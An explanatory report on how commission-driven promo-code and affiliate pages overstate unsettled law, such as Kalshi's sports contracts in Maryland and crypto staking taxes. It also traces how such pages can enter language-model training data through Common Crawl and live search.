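# How commercially motivated web content shapes language model beliefs on contested legal and financial questions

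## The question and the terms it needs

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of web pages, and many also search the web when answering questions. Some of those pages exist mainly to sell something. Their publishers often give a plain yes to legal and financial questions that courts and regulators have not settled, and a chatbot can repeat that answer. For example, a person in Baltimore might ask a chatbot, in the first week of December 2026, whether it is legal in Maryland to trade on Sunday's football game through Kalshi.

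Kalshi is a New York company that runs a prediction market, an exchange where people buy and sell contracts on whether something will happen. A "yes" contract on a Baltimore win costs between 1 and 99 cents and pays a dollar if Baltimore wins and nothing otherwise. Most people would call that a bet, but Kalshi calls it a swap, which is a kind of derivative. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) defines a derivative as a financial contract whose value comes from some underlying asset or variable. The label matters because states license and tax sports betting, while a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees derivatives. Kalshi argues that the CFTC's authority prevents states from regulating its contracts. Michigan Public's *Kalshi says it's not a sportsbook even as World Cup bets surge* (2026)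 reports that the app has in effect lowered the sports betting age from 21 to 18, and that the betting industry complains that prediction markets pay no state gaming taxes. Sieroty (2026), in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, quoted an analyst's figure of $18.8 billion in sports contracts across prediction markets for November, slightly more than the estimated total staked with online sportsbooks.

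The federal appeals courts, which each cover a group of states called a circuit, disagree about who is right. In April 2026 the Third Circuit ruled that New Jersey's regulator could not stop Kalshi from offering sports contracts (Front Office Sports, 2026). In August the Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada and held that trading such contracts is gambling (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win*, 2026). New Jersey then took its own case to the Supreme Court (ABC News, *Why is New Jersey taking the legal battle over prediction markets*, 2026). On 17 November the Fourth Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to stop Maryland's regulators from pursuing Kalshi (Raymond, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*, Reuters, 2026). The two judges in the majority reached that result on different grounds, and the third thought that the contracts were swaps, which only the CFTC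 could police. By Raymond's count, three appeals courts have now ruled against Kalshi and one for it.

None of this is final. A former CFTC lawyer quoted by Front Office Sports pointed out that the New Jersey and Nevada decisions came from preliminary-injunction proceedings, in which a court decides only whether to block enforcement while the case goes on. The Maryland ruling also came on a request for an injunction. According to the law professor Vladeck (2026) in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, the Supreme Court had three petitions before it by 9 November. Meanwhile, Utah had charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

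A good answer for the person in Baltimore would explain that Maryland treats these contracts as unlicensed sports betting, that an appeals court has let the state act on that view for now, and that the Supreme Court may still decide otherwise. It would add that the cases concern what the company may offer, and that the customer's own legal position is a separate question.

Commercial web pages give shorter answers. Of four that promote Kalshi sign-up codes, three include Maryland and one excludes it. In January the fantasy-sports site RotoWire (2026) answered "Where Legal?" with "All 50 States". CBS Sports' *Kalshi promo code* (2026), last verified on 15 May, also lists Kalshi as available in all 50 states, but notes that certain markets may be missing in some of them. Two weeks later FOX Sports' *Kalshi Promo Code FOXSPORTS* (2026) put the number at 42 and named Maryland among the eight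 exceptions. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Promo Code RATE55 for $55 Bonus in November 2026* (2026), updated twelve days after the Fourth Circuit ruled, gives the number as 46 states plus the District of Columbia, and Maryland is not among its four exceptions.

Most of these publishers qualify the headline somewhere. RotoWire mentions legal challenges, DeFi Rate describes several court orders further down, and SportsLine (2026) added a footnote to its "All 50 states" claim in March, warning that sports trading was not available in all of them. Part of the confusion comes from the word "legal". Under the heading "Where is Kalshi Legal?", RotoWire lists where Kalshi accepts customers, including states that are fighting it in court. But an exchange can accept an order from Baltimore whether or not Maryland law allows it to. DeFi Rate makes this distinction well below the sign-up button: "A platform accepting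 an order does not establish that the trade is permitted."

### Pages, corpora and models

Affiliate marketing means publishing content that earns a commission when a reader clicks through and signs up or buys. DeFi Rate discloses that it earns a commission on each sign-up through its link, and FOX Sports discloses that it may receive compensation. Because a page that nobody finds earns nothing, publishers use search engine optimisation (SEO), which means writing and structuring pages so that they rank high in search results. One result is the templated page, for which a publisher writes one skeleton and changes only the details, for instance to make a page for each state. A commercial page is any web page that its publisher wrote mainly to win customers or commissions, whether or not it is accurate.

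How such a page could affect a model depends on how developers build the model. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla study of where training text comes from, divides this work into two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a body of text too large for anyone to read, called the pretraining corpus. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. The archive covers only part of the web, and the sample is not representative because the crawler prioritises pages on domains that many other sites link to. Developers then use rules or classifiers, called quality filters, to select which crawled documents enter the corpus.

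After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given "Kalshi is legal in", it produces whatever tends to follow those words in its training text, and it doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training, which Baack calls fine-tuning, turns it into an assistant. In one prominent method, people rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt and write ideal answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards what they preferred. These preferences matter a good deal for legal questions, because the model will learn to give short, firm answers if the raters like them.

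A web page can also reach the user without the model being trained on it. In retrieval, software fetches web pages when the user asks a question and gives them to the model. The model may then have source cues, meaning information about where a text comes from, such as its web address. On a question of law, a court's address should carry more weight than a promo-code site's.

### Belief, calibration and error

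In this report, a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently across rewordings of a question, together with the probability it assigns to that answer. This definition implies nothing about inner experience. For example, a tester could ask whether someone in Baltimore can lawfully trade football contracts on Kalshi, then whether Maryland law lets Kalshi offer them, then whether it is true that Maryland forbids them. A model that takes the same position each time, and assigns it a probability of 90 per cent, has a belief. If its position changes when the question uses the word "forbids", the tester has learned that the model is sensitive to wording, but very little about what it believes about Maryland law. Similarly, if a model answers yes with a promotional page in its context and no without it, the yes repeats the page and doesn't count as the model's belief.

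Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a model gives 80 per cent confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct; if only sixty are, the model is overconfident. Users seldom see percentages, but they do see epistemic markers, words such as "clearly" or "probably" that signal certainty or doubt. A sentence with no marker comes across as certain.

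Calibration is harder to apply to unsettled law, because a claim such as "Kalshi's sports contracts are legal in Maryland" has no final answer to score it against. Some related claims can be scored. "The appeals courts disagree" is true today, and "the Supreme Court will side with the states" will prove true or false if the court takes a case. A model could assign sensible probabilities to both of these and still decline to say whether the contracts are legal.

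Overconfidence and error are separate faults, so an overconfident page may still be right. RotoWire published its "All 50 States" line in January, before any of the appeals rulings described above. If the Supreme Court eventually accepts Kalshi's argument, the line will look correct, but it will still have been overconfident when it was published, because nobody could have known then. A page can also hedge every sentence and get the facts wrong. A critic needs the right answer to show error, but can show overconfidence just by knowing how things stood when the publisher wrote. Contested questions are those on which informed people disagree and no authority has given a final answer. Much of the difficulty with them is that only the charge of overconfidence can be checked in time to be useful. Financial questions can be contested too, such as whether gold protects savings against inflation.

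### Four situations behind one flat answer

The right answer to a legal question takes a different form depending on what the law is, but marketing copy tends to treat four different situations as the same and describe them all as "legal in all 50 states."

The legal question in the Maryland case is whether federal derivatives law displaces a state's betting law for sports contracts. This is unsettled law, meaning a point that courts or regulators have not resolved or have resolved in conflicting ways. A model that answers with an unqualified yes or no makes up a ruling. It can instead truthfully report who holds which position, which decision currently governs in the relevant place, and what would settle the question.

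Sources sometimes misdescribe settled law. An exchange can list a new contract by self-certification, which means filing its own statement that the contract complies with the rules, and DeFi Rate correctly notes that such a filing is not CFTC approval. It is accurate to say that the CFTC regulates Kalshi, but false to say that it approved a self-certified contract. RotoWire's phrase "Backed by the CFTC" could mean either. In such cases the user needs a plain correction. Answering "experts disagree" would create doubt where there is none, and a model that hedges on every legal question would make that mistake.

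Other answers depend on the user's location or circumstances. Betting with an ordinary sportsbook is lawful in some states and unlawful in others, and these differences grew after the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban in 2018 (Babar, 2026, *Place Your Bets*). For prediction markets, DeFi Rate tells readers that the rules depend on where they are when they trade, whatever their home address. It also describes a temporary order in Louisiana that covers people located in that state. A useful reply gives conditional answers, each of which can be firm, or asks the user where they will be and how old they are.

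The law may also have changed recently. On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule that allows most sports contracts, though some remain prohibited, including those on player injuries or officiating decisions. It will replace Rule 40.11, which the Ninth Circuit had read as a blanket ban on contracts involving gaming. According to Sieroty, the new rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so it can apply no earlier than early February 2027. A correct answer therefore has to say which rule applies now and when that will change. A model that finished training in autumn 2026 could describe the old rule accurately and still mislead people who ask in spring 2027. The new rule also doesn't settle the larger dispute. Kalshi's lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that it makes the court's reading of the old rule moot, but that is one party's argument.

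The question from the person in Baltimore involves most of these issues. The central point of law is open, the answer varies with location, and a federal rule changed that week. If the chatbot hasn't checked how the exchange listed the contract but says the CFTC approved it, it may also misdescribe the contract's status.

### From incentive to answer

The suspected route from a promotional page to a chatbot's reply has seven links. A commission gives a publisher a reason to tell readers that they can sign up wherever they live (the incentive). The publisher puts that claim on one page, or on fifty templated ones (the page). Common Crawl or a developer's own crawler copies it (the crawl). A quality filter keeps it or removes it (the filter). If the text survives, the model trains on it and becomes slightly more likely to produce similar sentences (pretraining). Raters and developers then shape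 how the model responds to questions, which can strengthen the claim, weaken it or leave it unchanged (post-training). A user asks a question, and the model replies (the answer). Live search is a second route, in which a search engine ranks the page and the model reads it during the conversation, so the claim can reach the user without being in the training data. Researchers have measured single links far more often than they have followed one claim through all seven. Outsiders can hardly do the latter for commercial chatbots, because developers often keep their training data secret. Baack found that OpenAI and Meta had published no information about the training data for GPT-4 and Llama 2.

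## Why commercial pages present unsettled questions as settled

### How an affiliate earns money

Companies usually pay affiliates either a fixed fee for each customer who signs up or a share of the money the company later makes from that customer. Some contracts combine the two. Peigné, Maggiore and colleagues (2026), in *Social media influencers steer millions of Europeans to unlicensed gambling websites*, obtained the terms of one such deal from a streamer who had promoted online casinos. He received €100 for each player who signed up through his link, plus 40 per cent of the player's later losses. He would therefore earn €300 from a player who lost €500, and nothing from a viewer who didn't sign up.

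Neither payment depends on whether the affiliate described the law correctly. *The Impact of Online Affiliate Marketing on Web Search* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this explains much of the poor affiliate content on the web. Revenue depends on how many referrals turn into sales, not on the quality of the text, so publishers write for the search engine instead of the reader.

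Questions of the form "is X legal" are attractive to publishers who are paid for sign-ups. Someone who types "is Kalshi legal in Maryland" already knows the product, probably wants to use it, and may have only this one doubt left. Suppose 1,000 such people read a page and the exchange pays the publisher $50 per sign-up. If the publisher answers with a plain yes and 60 readers sign up, it earns $3,000. If it explains that an appeals court has just let Maryland pursue the company, and 20 of those 60 decide to wait, it earns $2,000. These figures are invented, and the real loss could be much smaller, but the publisher has a reason to leave out the lawsuit as long as some readers would leave on learning about it. The careful answer also costs more to produce, because somebody has to follow the case and update the text.

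Affiliates have a financial reason to be accurate about which states an exchange accepts sign-ups from, because the exchange has no reason to pay commission on customers it turns away. They have much less reason to find out where the contracts are lawful. This may be why promo-code pages so often use "legal" to mean "available".

Regulators can make careless claims expensive, at least in principle. Agcom, Italy's internet regulator, fined one streamer's company €700,000 in 2022 and €1.6 million in 2024 for illegal gambling advertising. Peigné and colleagues report that, as of February 2026, the company had appealed against both fines and paid neither.

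### Templates and distant disclaimers

Once a publisher has written one page that answers "Is Kalshi legal in Maryland?", templated pages for the other 49 states cost very little. With ten platforms and fifty states, one text becomes 500 pages, each aimed at a query that few people type and few rivals bother to compete for. (Developers try to remove some of this repetition from training data, with mixed results.)

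Using the same page skeleton for every state works well enough for opening hours or shipping costs. It is a bad fit for betting law because the skeleton holds constant what differs between states. The pages also go out of date. After a ruling on Ohio and Tennessee in September 2026 and another on Maryland in November, someone had to find and rewrite the affected pages. Until a page was rewritten, readers saw the default answer.

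Publishers often handle the remaining risk with a disclaimer placed away from the claim. SportsLine used a footnote, and DeFi Rate put its explanation far below the sign-up button. The headline attracts sign-ups, and readers who have already been told "yes" have little reason to scroll down to the disclaimer. The publisher can still cite it if a reader or regulator complains.

### What ranks well in search

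The most detailed measurements suggest that search engines don't simply favour short pages with direct answers. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) collected the top 20 results for 7,392 product queries, such as "best headphones", from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They collected results once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, for a total of 6.6 million. They counted a page as using affiliate marketing if it contained at least one link that matched the patterns of nine large affiliate networks.

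Affiliate links appeared on 29 per cent of the pages from Startpage, 42 per cent from Bing and 41 per cent from DuckDuckGo, compared with 2.35 per cent in the baseline, a collection of popular web pages called ClueWeb22. Part of this gap comes from the queries, since people who write about the best headphones tend to link to shops. To allow for that, the researchers ran the same queries over ClueWeb22 with ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages by simple word matching, and 18 per cent of its results had affiliate links. The share was therefore 1.6 to 2.3 times as high on the commercial engines. Publishers' optimisation for Google and Bing could explain the difference, but so could ChatNoir's weaker ability to find reviews or its smaller collection.

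Pages nearer the top of the results had more affiliate links on average, with a correlation of −0.99 between rank number and average link count. This overstates how closely links and rank are related for individual pages, because it compares averages for 20 ranks. The researchers could not use links to predict where an individual page would rank. Higher-ranked pages were also longer and easier to read, with more repetitive vocabulary and more headings per paragraph.

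A successful commercial page seems to be long, with many headings and simple text under each. Such a page can give a three-word legal answer under one heading, as RotoWire did with "All 50 States" under "Where Legal?", and qualify it somewhere else. However, the researchers ran no legal queries, so applying their findings to "is Kalshi legal" is an inference.

Bevendorff and colleagues also sorted the most frequent websites by hand. Magazines and newspapers with a separate product-review section were the most common new entries among Google's 30 most frequent sites, and the researchers took this as a hint that such sections are lucrative. CBS Sports and FOX Sports similarly publish promo codes under a familiar sports brand.

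During the study, Google's ranking updates removed many affiliate pages, which then recovered in the rankings until the next update. Between February and August 2023, Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy results by almost 70 per cent. These rates are more than three years old and may no longer be current. In March 2024 Google announced policies against mass-produced pages and against third-party content that exploits an established site's ranking. Both policies could affect promo-code pages, but the older data can't show whether they did.

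Affiliate pages are much rarer in the raw material of training corpora. In their 2022 study, Bevendorff and colleagues searched three Common Crawl archives, from 2020, 2021 and 2022, for English pages of at least 500 words with links to Amazon's affiliate programme. They found 3.5 million among the 2.9 billion pages in the 2022 archive, or about 0.12 per cent, and similar shares in the other two. This is a minimum for affiliate content as a whole, because the count leaves out pages that link only to other affiliate networks or earn money only from sign-ups. A Kalshi promo-code page would be counted only if it also linked to Amazon's programme.

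The study also found that pages with more than 40 affiliate links were almost always spam. Among pages with fewer links, the researchers' 28 surface measures, such as text length and variety of vocabulary, could not reliably separate honest reviews from imitations. A promo-code page with a handful of links and fluent prose is therefore hard to classify.

### Copying the page at the top

A flat answer can also spread even if the ranking formula doesn't favor it. Publishers can't see how a search engine scores pages, but they can see which page comes first, so they copy it. Economists call this herding. Each person follows those ahead, assuming they know something, and the whole group can end up making a poor choice.

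*Driving the Herd* (Goren and Tennenholtz, 2021) tested the idea in 240 ranking competitions among 100 students. Each competition had one query and five rounds. In every round, the students saw the previous ranking and all the competing texts, then revised their own texts of up to 150 words. They earned bonus marks for ranking well. In 150 of the competitions, the experimenters put their own text in first place, regardless of how the ranking formula would have scored it.

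The students copied the planted texts. When the planted text was very short, about 30 words compared with 133 in the sample text they had started from, they shortened their own texts sharply over the first four rounds. When it mentioned the topic but didn't answer the question, their texts also became much less relevant. When it avoided the words of the query, the students removed those words from their own texts, even though they knew that search engines look for them. Some of these effects weakened in the last round or two, probably because the students noticed that copying wasn't improving their rank.

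The participants were students writing short texts for course credit, and none of the planted texts made a false legal claim. A real publisher also risks more than a few marks. But the conditions that led the students to copy also exist on the web, where publishers can't see the ranking formula but can see which page ranks first. If the publisher of the top result for "is Kalshi legal" writes "all 50 states", competitors have a reason to write the same, and a reader who finds ten pages in agreement may be reading one publisher's guess copied by nine others.

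### Sports contracts and a moving legal target

Kalshi can escape state betting law only if courts accept that its sports contracts are swaps and that federal law displaces the states' own rules for them. The federal definition of a swap covers contracts that depend on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. A football result has consequences for some people, but it's much less clear that Congress meant the definition to cover contracts on football results.

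The dispute about that definition came up again in September 2026, when a third appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026). The ruling covered two cases. Kalshi had appealed its loss before a federal trial judge in Ohio, and Tennessee's officials had appealed their loss to Kalshi before another in Nashville. The appeals court sided with both states. According to The Block's *Kalshi loses appeal over Ohio and Tennessee sports betting laws* (2026), the three judges were unanimous and pointed to Kalshi's concession in earlier litigation that its sports contracts have "no inherent economic significance".

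In October, two associations of gaming regulators told the Supreme Court that the same Kalshi contract is subject to state law in some places but shielded from it in New Jersey, according to Tupikova's *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court* (2026). Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia also urged the court to take New Jersey's case, Tupikova reported in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026).

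The CFTC was meanwhile moving in the opposite direction. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) describes two rules that the agency published that month. One excludes bets with licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap, and the other, then still a proposal, would write event contracts into it. The exclusion addresses an awkward consequence of Kalshi's argument, that if a contract on a football game is a swap, an ordinary bet on the same game looks like one too.

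The law was still unsettled in early December 2026. On 4 December the CFTC approved an amendment to Rule 40.11 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The amended rule sets out how the agency will judge event contracts tied to terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026). The following Monday, Kalshi asked the Supreme Court to delay its review of a prediction markets case because of the new rules (Yang, *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*).

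The promotional pages look different when set beside the rulings that existed when their publishers wrote or last checked them.

| Date in 2026 | Where the publisher said Kalshi was legal or available | Federal appeals rulings by then |
|---|---|---|
| January | RotoWire: all 50 states | None |
| March | SportsLine: all 50 states, with a footnote on sports | None |
| 15 May | CBS Sports: all 50 states, with some markets missing | One for Kalshi |
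| Late May | FOX Sports: 42 states | One for Kalshi |
| 29 November | DeFi Rate: 46 states and the District of Columbia | One for Kalshi, three against |

CBS Sports and FOX Sports published lists within two weeks of each other that differed by eight states, though no appeals court ruled in between. The November list has fewer exceptions than the one from late May, even though Kalshi had lost three appeals in the meantime. This suggests that something other than the court decisions determines the lists, most likely where Kalshi takes orders. Each row comes from a different publisher, however, so the differences don't show a trend.

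Some commercial publishers do report that a question is unsettled. InsideBitcoins, which compares brokers and has a section on the best Bitcoin casinos, reported the Maryland decision within two days. In *Fourth Circuit backs Maryland against Kalshi in markets case*, Halvorsen (2026) wrote that the ruling let Maryland enforce its gambling laws and deepened a split between the courts. The same company can publish both news articles, which attract readers by reporting what changed, and promo-code pages, which have to persuade readers to sign up.

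Another, more respectable way to reach the flat answer is to repeat an official position. NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) notes that the CFTC claims authority over these contracts and that the Trump administration strongly backs the industry. A publisher who writes "federally regulated, so legal nationwide" can therefore cite a real agency for "federally regulated," but states are disputing in court whether that makes the contracts legal nationwide.

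### Staking rewards and an official answer

Taxes on crypto staking are a milder example of the same problem. In staking, people commit cryptocurrency to help a network check transactions, and they receive new coins as a reward. They might owe tax when the coins arrive or only when they sell them. Someone who receives coins worth $1,000 and later sells them for $400 would have $1,000 of income and a $600 capital loss if the tax falls on receipt, but only $400 of income if it falls on sale. US law limits how much of the capital loss they can deduct.

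The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had issued no ruling specifically on staking when Joshua and Jessica Jarrett, a Tennessee couple, sued for a refund in 2021. They argued that new coins are like a baker's bread or a writer's manuscript, which the law doesn't tax until the maker sells it. The government refunded their money, and the courts dismissed the case as moot without deciding who was right. In July 2023 the IRS ruled that most individual taxpayers must count staking rewards as income once they can sell or transfer them (Revenue Ruling 2023-14). Joshua Jarrett sued again in 2024 over a later tax year.

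A revenue ruling explains how the IRS interprets the law, and a court can disagree with it. It still gives someone filling in a tax return much firmer guidance than anyone in Baltimore has on sports contracts. A tax software company is correct to write "the IRS treats staking rewards as income when you receive them", but "staking rewards are income when you receive them" presents the agency's interpretation as settled law. The shorter sentence would have been an even greater overstatement in 2022, before the IRS issued its ruling on staking rewards.

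Congress may change the answer. Ripon Advance's *Carey introduces bill to clarify taxes on crypto mining, staking* (2026) describes a June House bill that would keep taxation on receipt as the default but let taxpayers choose to have the coins treated much like property they made themselves, which is close to what the Jarretts wanted. Cohn's *House committee advances digital asset, EFIN and gambling tax bills* (2026) reports that the House's tax-writing committee advanced a separate bill, the Digital Asset Tax Certainty Act, in September. Neither step changed the law. A publisher that announces a new staking rule because of a committee vote would repeat RotoWire's mistake with a statute instead of a court case.

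### When sellers prefer doubt

Sellers have the opposite incentive when the law is settled against them. A clear answer would lose the customer, but calling the question "a grey area" keeps the sale possible. The tobacco industry is the best-known case. By the late 1960s the evidence that smoking causes cancer was strong, and a 1969 memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product." The company only had to persuade smokers that the question was still open, not that cigarettes were safe.

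Most European governments require online gambling sites to hold a domestic licence, but Peigné and colleagues found streamers in at least seven countries promoting sites that had none. An Italian streamer with several channels, one of the few to publish a detailed disclaimer, told viewers that it was "the user's responsibility to verify that the site is legal" where they lived. That question had a clear answer for Italian viewers, because the sites had no Italian licence, but the disclaimer left each viewer to research it. This may have been carelessness rather than strategy, since the journalists found no evidence that all the streamers knew the sites were unlicensed.

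The tone of a commercial page is therefore a poor guide to whether the law is settled. Sellers benefit from sounding certain while courts are divided, and from sounding unsure after courts rule against them. Readers can often tell whether a question is really unsettled by checking who has taken each side. For sports contracts in Maryland, those taking sides include four appeals courts, a federal agency and dozens of states. A seller who calls an unlicensed casino a legal grey area should likewise be able to name a court or regulator that agrees.

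## How commercial pages get into training data

A promo-code page can enter a pretraining corpus only if a crawler finds it, the site permits copying, and a developer keeps the copy. For most open corpora, the crawler is Common Crawl's CCBot.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl knows of far more pages than it fetches. Baack reports that its database held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023. The July 2026 crawl contained 2.14 billion pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*. To decide what to fetch, Common Crawl gives each domain a score called harmonic centrality, which measures how easily someone could reach the domain by following links from the rest of the web:

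H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from domain y to domain x, and the sum runs over all domains other than x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to x adds nothing.

Common Crawl gives each page its domain's score, adds points if it hasn't fetched the page recently, and takes more pages from domains with higher scores. Links from other sites raise a domain's score, so a promo-code page on CBS Sports' site benefits from links to the site's match reports, an advantage the same text wouldn't have on a new affiliate site.

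Under this formula, a link from a well-connected domain raises a site's score far more than links from obscure ones. Suppose nobody links to an affiliate site yet. Ten links from blogs that nobody links to would raise its score to 10. A single link from a domain that a million others link to directly would raise it to 500,001, because that domain adds 1 and each of the million adds 1/2. In *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, Common Crawl (2026) told the SEO trade that one link from a site in the web's core could do more than dozens from isolated sites, and that domains with higher scores get crawled more often. In the Search Engine Journal article, the co-founder of an SEO agency also recommends links from well-connected sites and jokes about buying them. Neither measured how many extra captures a link produces.

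Common Crawl chose harmonic centrality because its staff think it avoids spam better than the alternatives. *BUbiNG* (2016), a paper about a web crawler, gives some support for this. It ranked websites by several measures, and spam and service sites took most of the top ten places when the measure was incoming links or Google's original PageRank score. Harmonic centrality put more relevant sites there. But a measure that keeps link farms out of the top ten can still give good scores to unreliable sites that real people link to. *A Golden Age* (2023) found that conspiracy-theory sites had above-average harmonic centrality in Common Crawl's data from early 2021. Staff also intervene manually against spam, but mainly to stop the crawler from getting stuck in webs of linked junk pages, so an affiliate page on an ordinary website wouldn't prompt them to act.

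*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from inside Common Crawl, is the best test of whether the score finds good pages. For 5.65 million hosts (roughly, websites), Ostendorff compared the share of known pages that Common Crawl had fetched with the share of fetched pages that passed a strict quality filter. The correlation was −0.08, so Common Crawl doesn't crawl good sites more thoroughly than bad ones. In a simulation that could fetch only a tenth of the pages, starting with the most central hosts yielded 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as a random order, depending on the classifier. Perfect knowledge of each host's quality would have yielded 4 to 8 times as many as a random order.

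"Quality" here means a classifier's estimate of how useful a page is for training, so the study doesn't measure accuracy. But the high-scoring pages that Common Crawl knew about and didn't collect came disproportionately from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories, which are more likely than a promo-code site to report a court ruling correctly.

Ostendorff also found that, for most hosts, Common Crawl had fetched nearly all the pages in its database, so a small affiliate's main problem is probably getting its pages into that database. In the Search Engine Journal article, the author checked his own site and found 42 of its 97 listed pages in the July 2026 crawl. Anyone can run the same check on a promo-code page, because Common Crawl's index is public.

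### Who blocks crawlers

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but research cited in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's survey, described below, found that the crawlers of Common Crawl, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta complied. Common Crawl's *AI Optimization Is Here* (2025) explains that its crawler, CCBot, treats the absence of a blocking rule as permission to crawl.

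News publishers have increasingly barred AI crawlers from their sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares 3,369 news sites that a rating organisation considers reliable with 710 that it considers sources of misinformation. Among the reliable sites with a robots.txt file, the share barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to 60 per cent in May 2025. Among the misinformation sites, it was still only 9 per cent. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) surveys the million most-visited websites in September 2025 and includes a figure for shopping sites.

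| Websites | Crawler | Share that bar it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable news sites, May 2025 | Common Crawl's CCBot | 48.3% |
| Misinformation sites, May 2025 | Common Crawl's CCBot | 3.1% |
| Top million websites, September 2025 | Common Crawl's CCBot | 9.5% |
| News outlets rated high for factual reporting, September 2025 | OpenAI's GPTBot | 55.4% |
| News outlets rated low for factual reporting, September 2025 | OpenAI's GPTBot | 3.7% |
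| Shopping sites, September 2025 | OpenAI's GPTBot | 4.0% |

If news sites leave a crawl and commercial sites stay, the commercial share rises even when nobody writes another commercial page. Suppose the web has 100 pages on whether Kalshi is legal in Maryland, 40 from news sites and 60 from affiliates. If half the news pages disappear from the crawl, the affiliates' share rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

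FineWeb, an open English corpus made from Common Crawl, shows some evidence of such a shift. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared a release from 2020 with one from 2025 and found that the share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting had fallen from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent. They didn't claim that blocking caused the fall, and growth elsewhere on the web could also explain it. They also found, however, that the share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent afterwards, so the corpus's quality didn't fall by that measure.

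The effect on promo-code pages is hard to predict for several reasons. Neither survey reports affiliate sites separately. The shopping category includes coupon sites, but a site about betting could fall under gambling or sports. Some news brands also publish promo codes, and if one of them bars CCBot from its whole site, Common Crawl misses those pages as well as the journalism. Some publishers, including the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*, bar other AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's under licensing deals, so OpenAI may have news text that open corpora lack.

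Besides using robots.txt, sites can block crawlers by refusing their requests. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the reliable sites and a similar share of the misinformation sites refused to serve the page, so the gap between the two groups disappeared on this measure.

Some site owners don't know that they are blocking AI crawlers. Search Engine Journal reports that Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, has blocked these crawlers by default on new domains since July 2025. It also cites a count of about 492,000 sites that name CCBot in robots.txt, about 95 per cent of them to block it. An affiliate who wants to be in the training data may be blocking crawlers by accident.

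### Common Crawl's advice to businesses

Common Crawl has itself urged businesses to stop blocking crawlers. In September 2025 its web intelligence lead, Stephen Burns, who also worked in SEO at U.S. Bank, published a post titled *From SEO to AIO* (AI optimisation). Burns (2025) told businesses that they had to be in training data to stay discoverable: "If you're not in the crawl, you're not in the model". He advised them to check for such blocks, to publish in English as well as their local language, and to syndicate their content across several domains so that more of it would survive processing.

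The advice on syndication matters most for contested questions, because a publisher who places one article on five domains gives the crawler five chances to copy the same claim.

Burns's evidence for the slogan was weak. He wrote that customers had found his motorcycle repair business through ChatGPT, and that chatbots failed to recommend a Los Angeles children's hospital because its site blocked AI crawlers. Either result could have come from live search rather than training data. He also conceded that models still learn about brands from reviews and forums when the brands' own sites are missing from the crawl.

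By January 2026 Common Crawl's *From SEO to AIO* (2025) carried an unexplained note that it "has been marked as obsolete". This should not be read as a change of position, since the version on the organisation's blog site in May 2026 had no such note. The following month Burns (2026), in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, offered SEO practitioners a free guide to checking their sites' access and repeated the slogan almost word for word.

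These posts show what Common Crawl tells marketers, but not how many have acted on it. The organisation's August 2025 post gives one example. After a colleague asked why an AI platform mentioned obscure competitors instead of their brand, an SEO manager discovered that his company had blocked CCBot for years. The company then changed its rules.

### What the crawl contains

*Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest survey of Common Crawl's contents. It applied classifiers trained on a small set of labelled pages to more than 90 crawls, up to August 2023. Over 65 per cent of the documents were news articles, blogs or "websites", a label that covered the homepages of organisations, products and people. Finance, law and science were among the least common subjects.

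That scarcity may matter more than the total amount of marketing on the web. Pages with Amazon affiliate links made up only 0.12 per cent of all pages in the figure cited in the previous section, but on a narrow legal question, where the crawl holds little else, a few dozen promotional pages could be most of the text. Parmar and colleagues recommended that developers add court records and company filings from other sources. This would help with case law in general, but it would help with sports contracts only if the records include the recent rulings on them.

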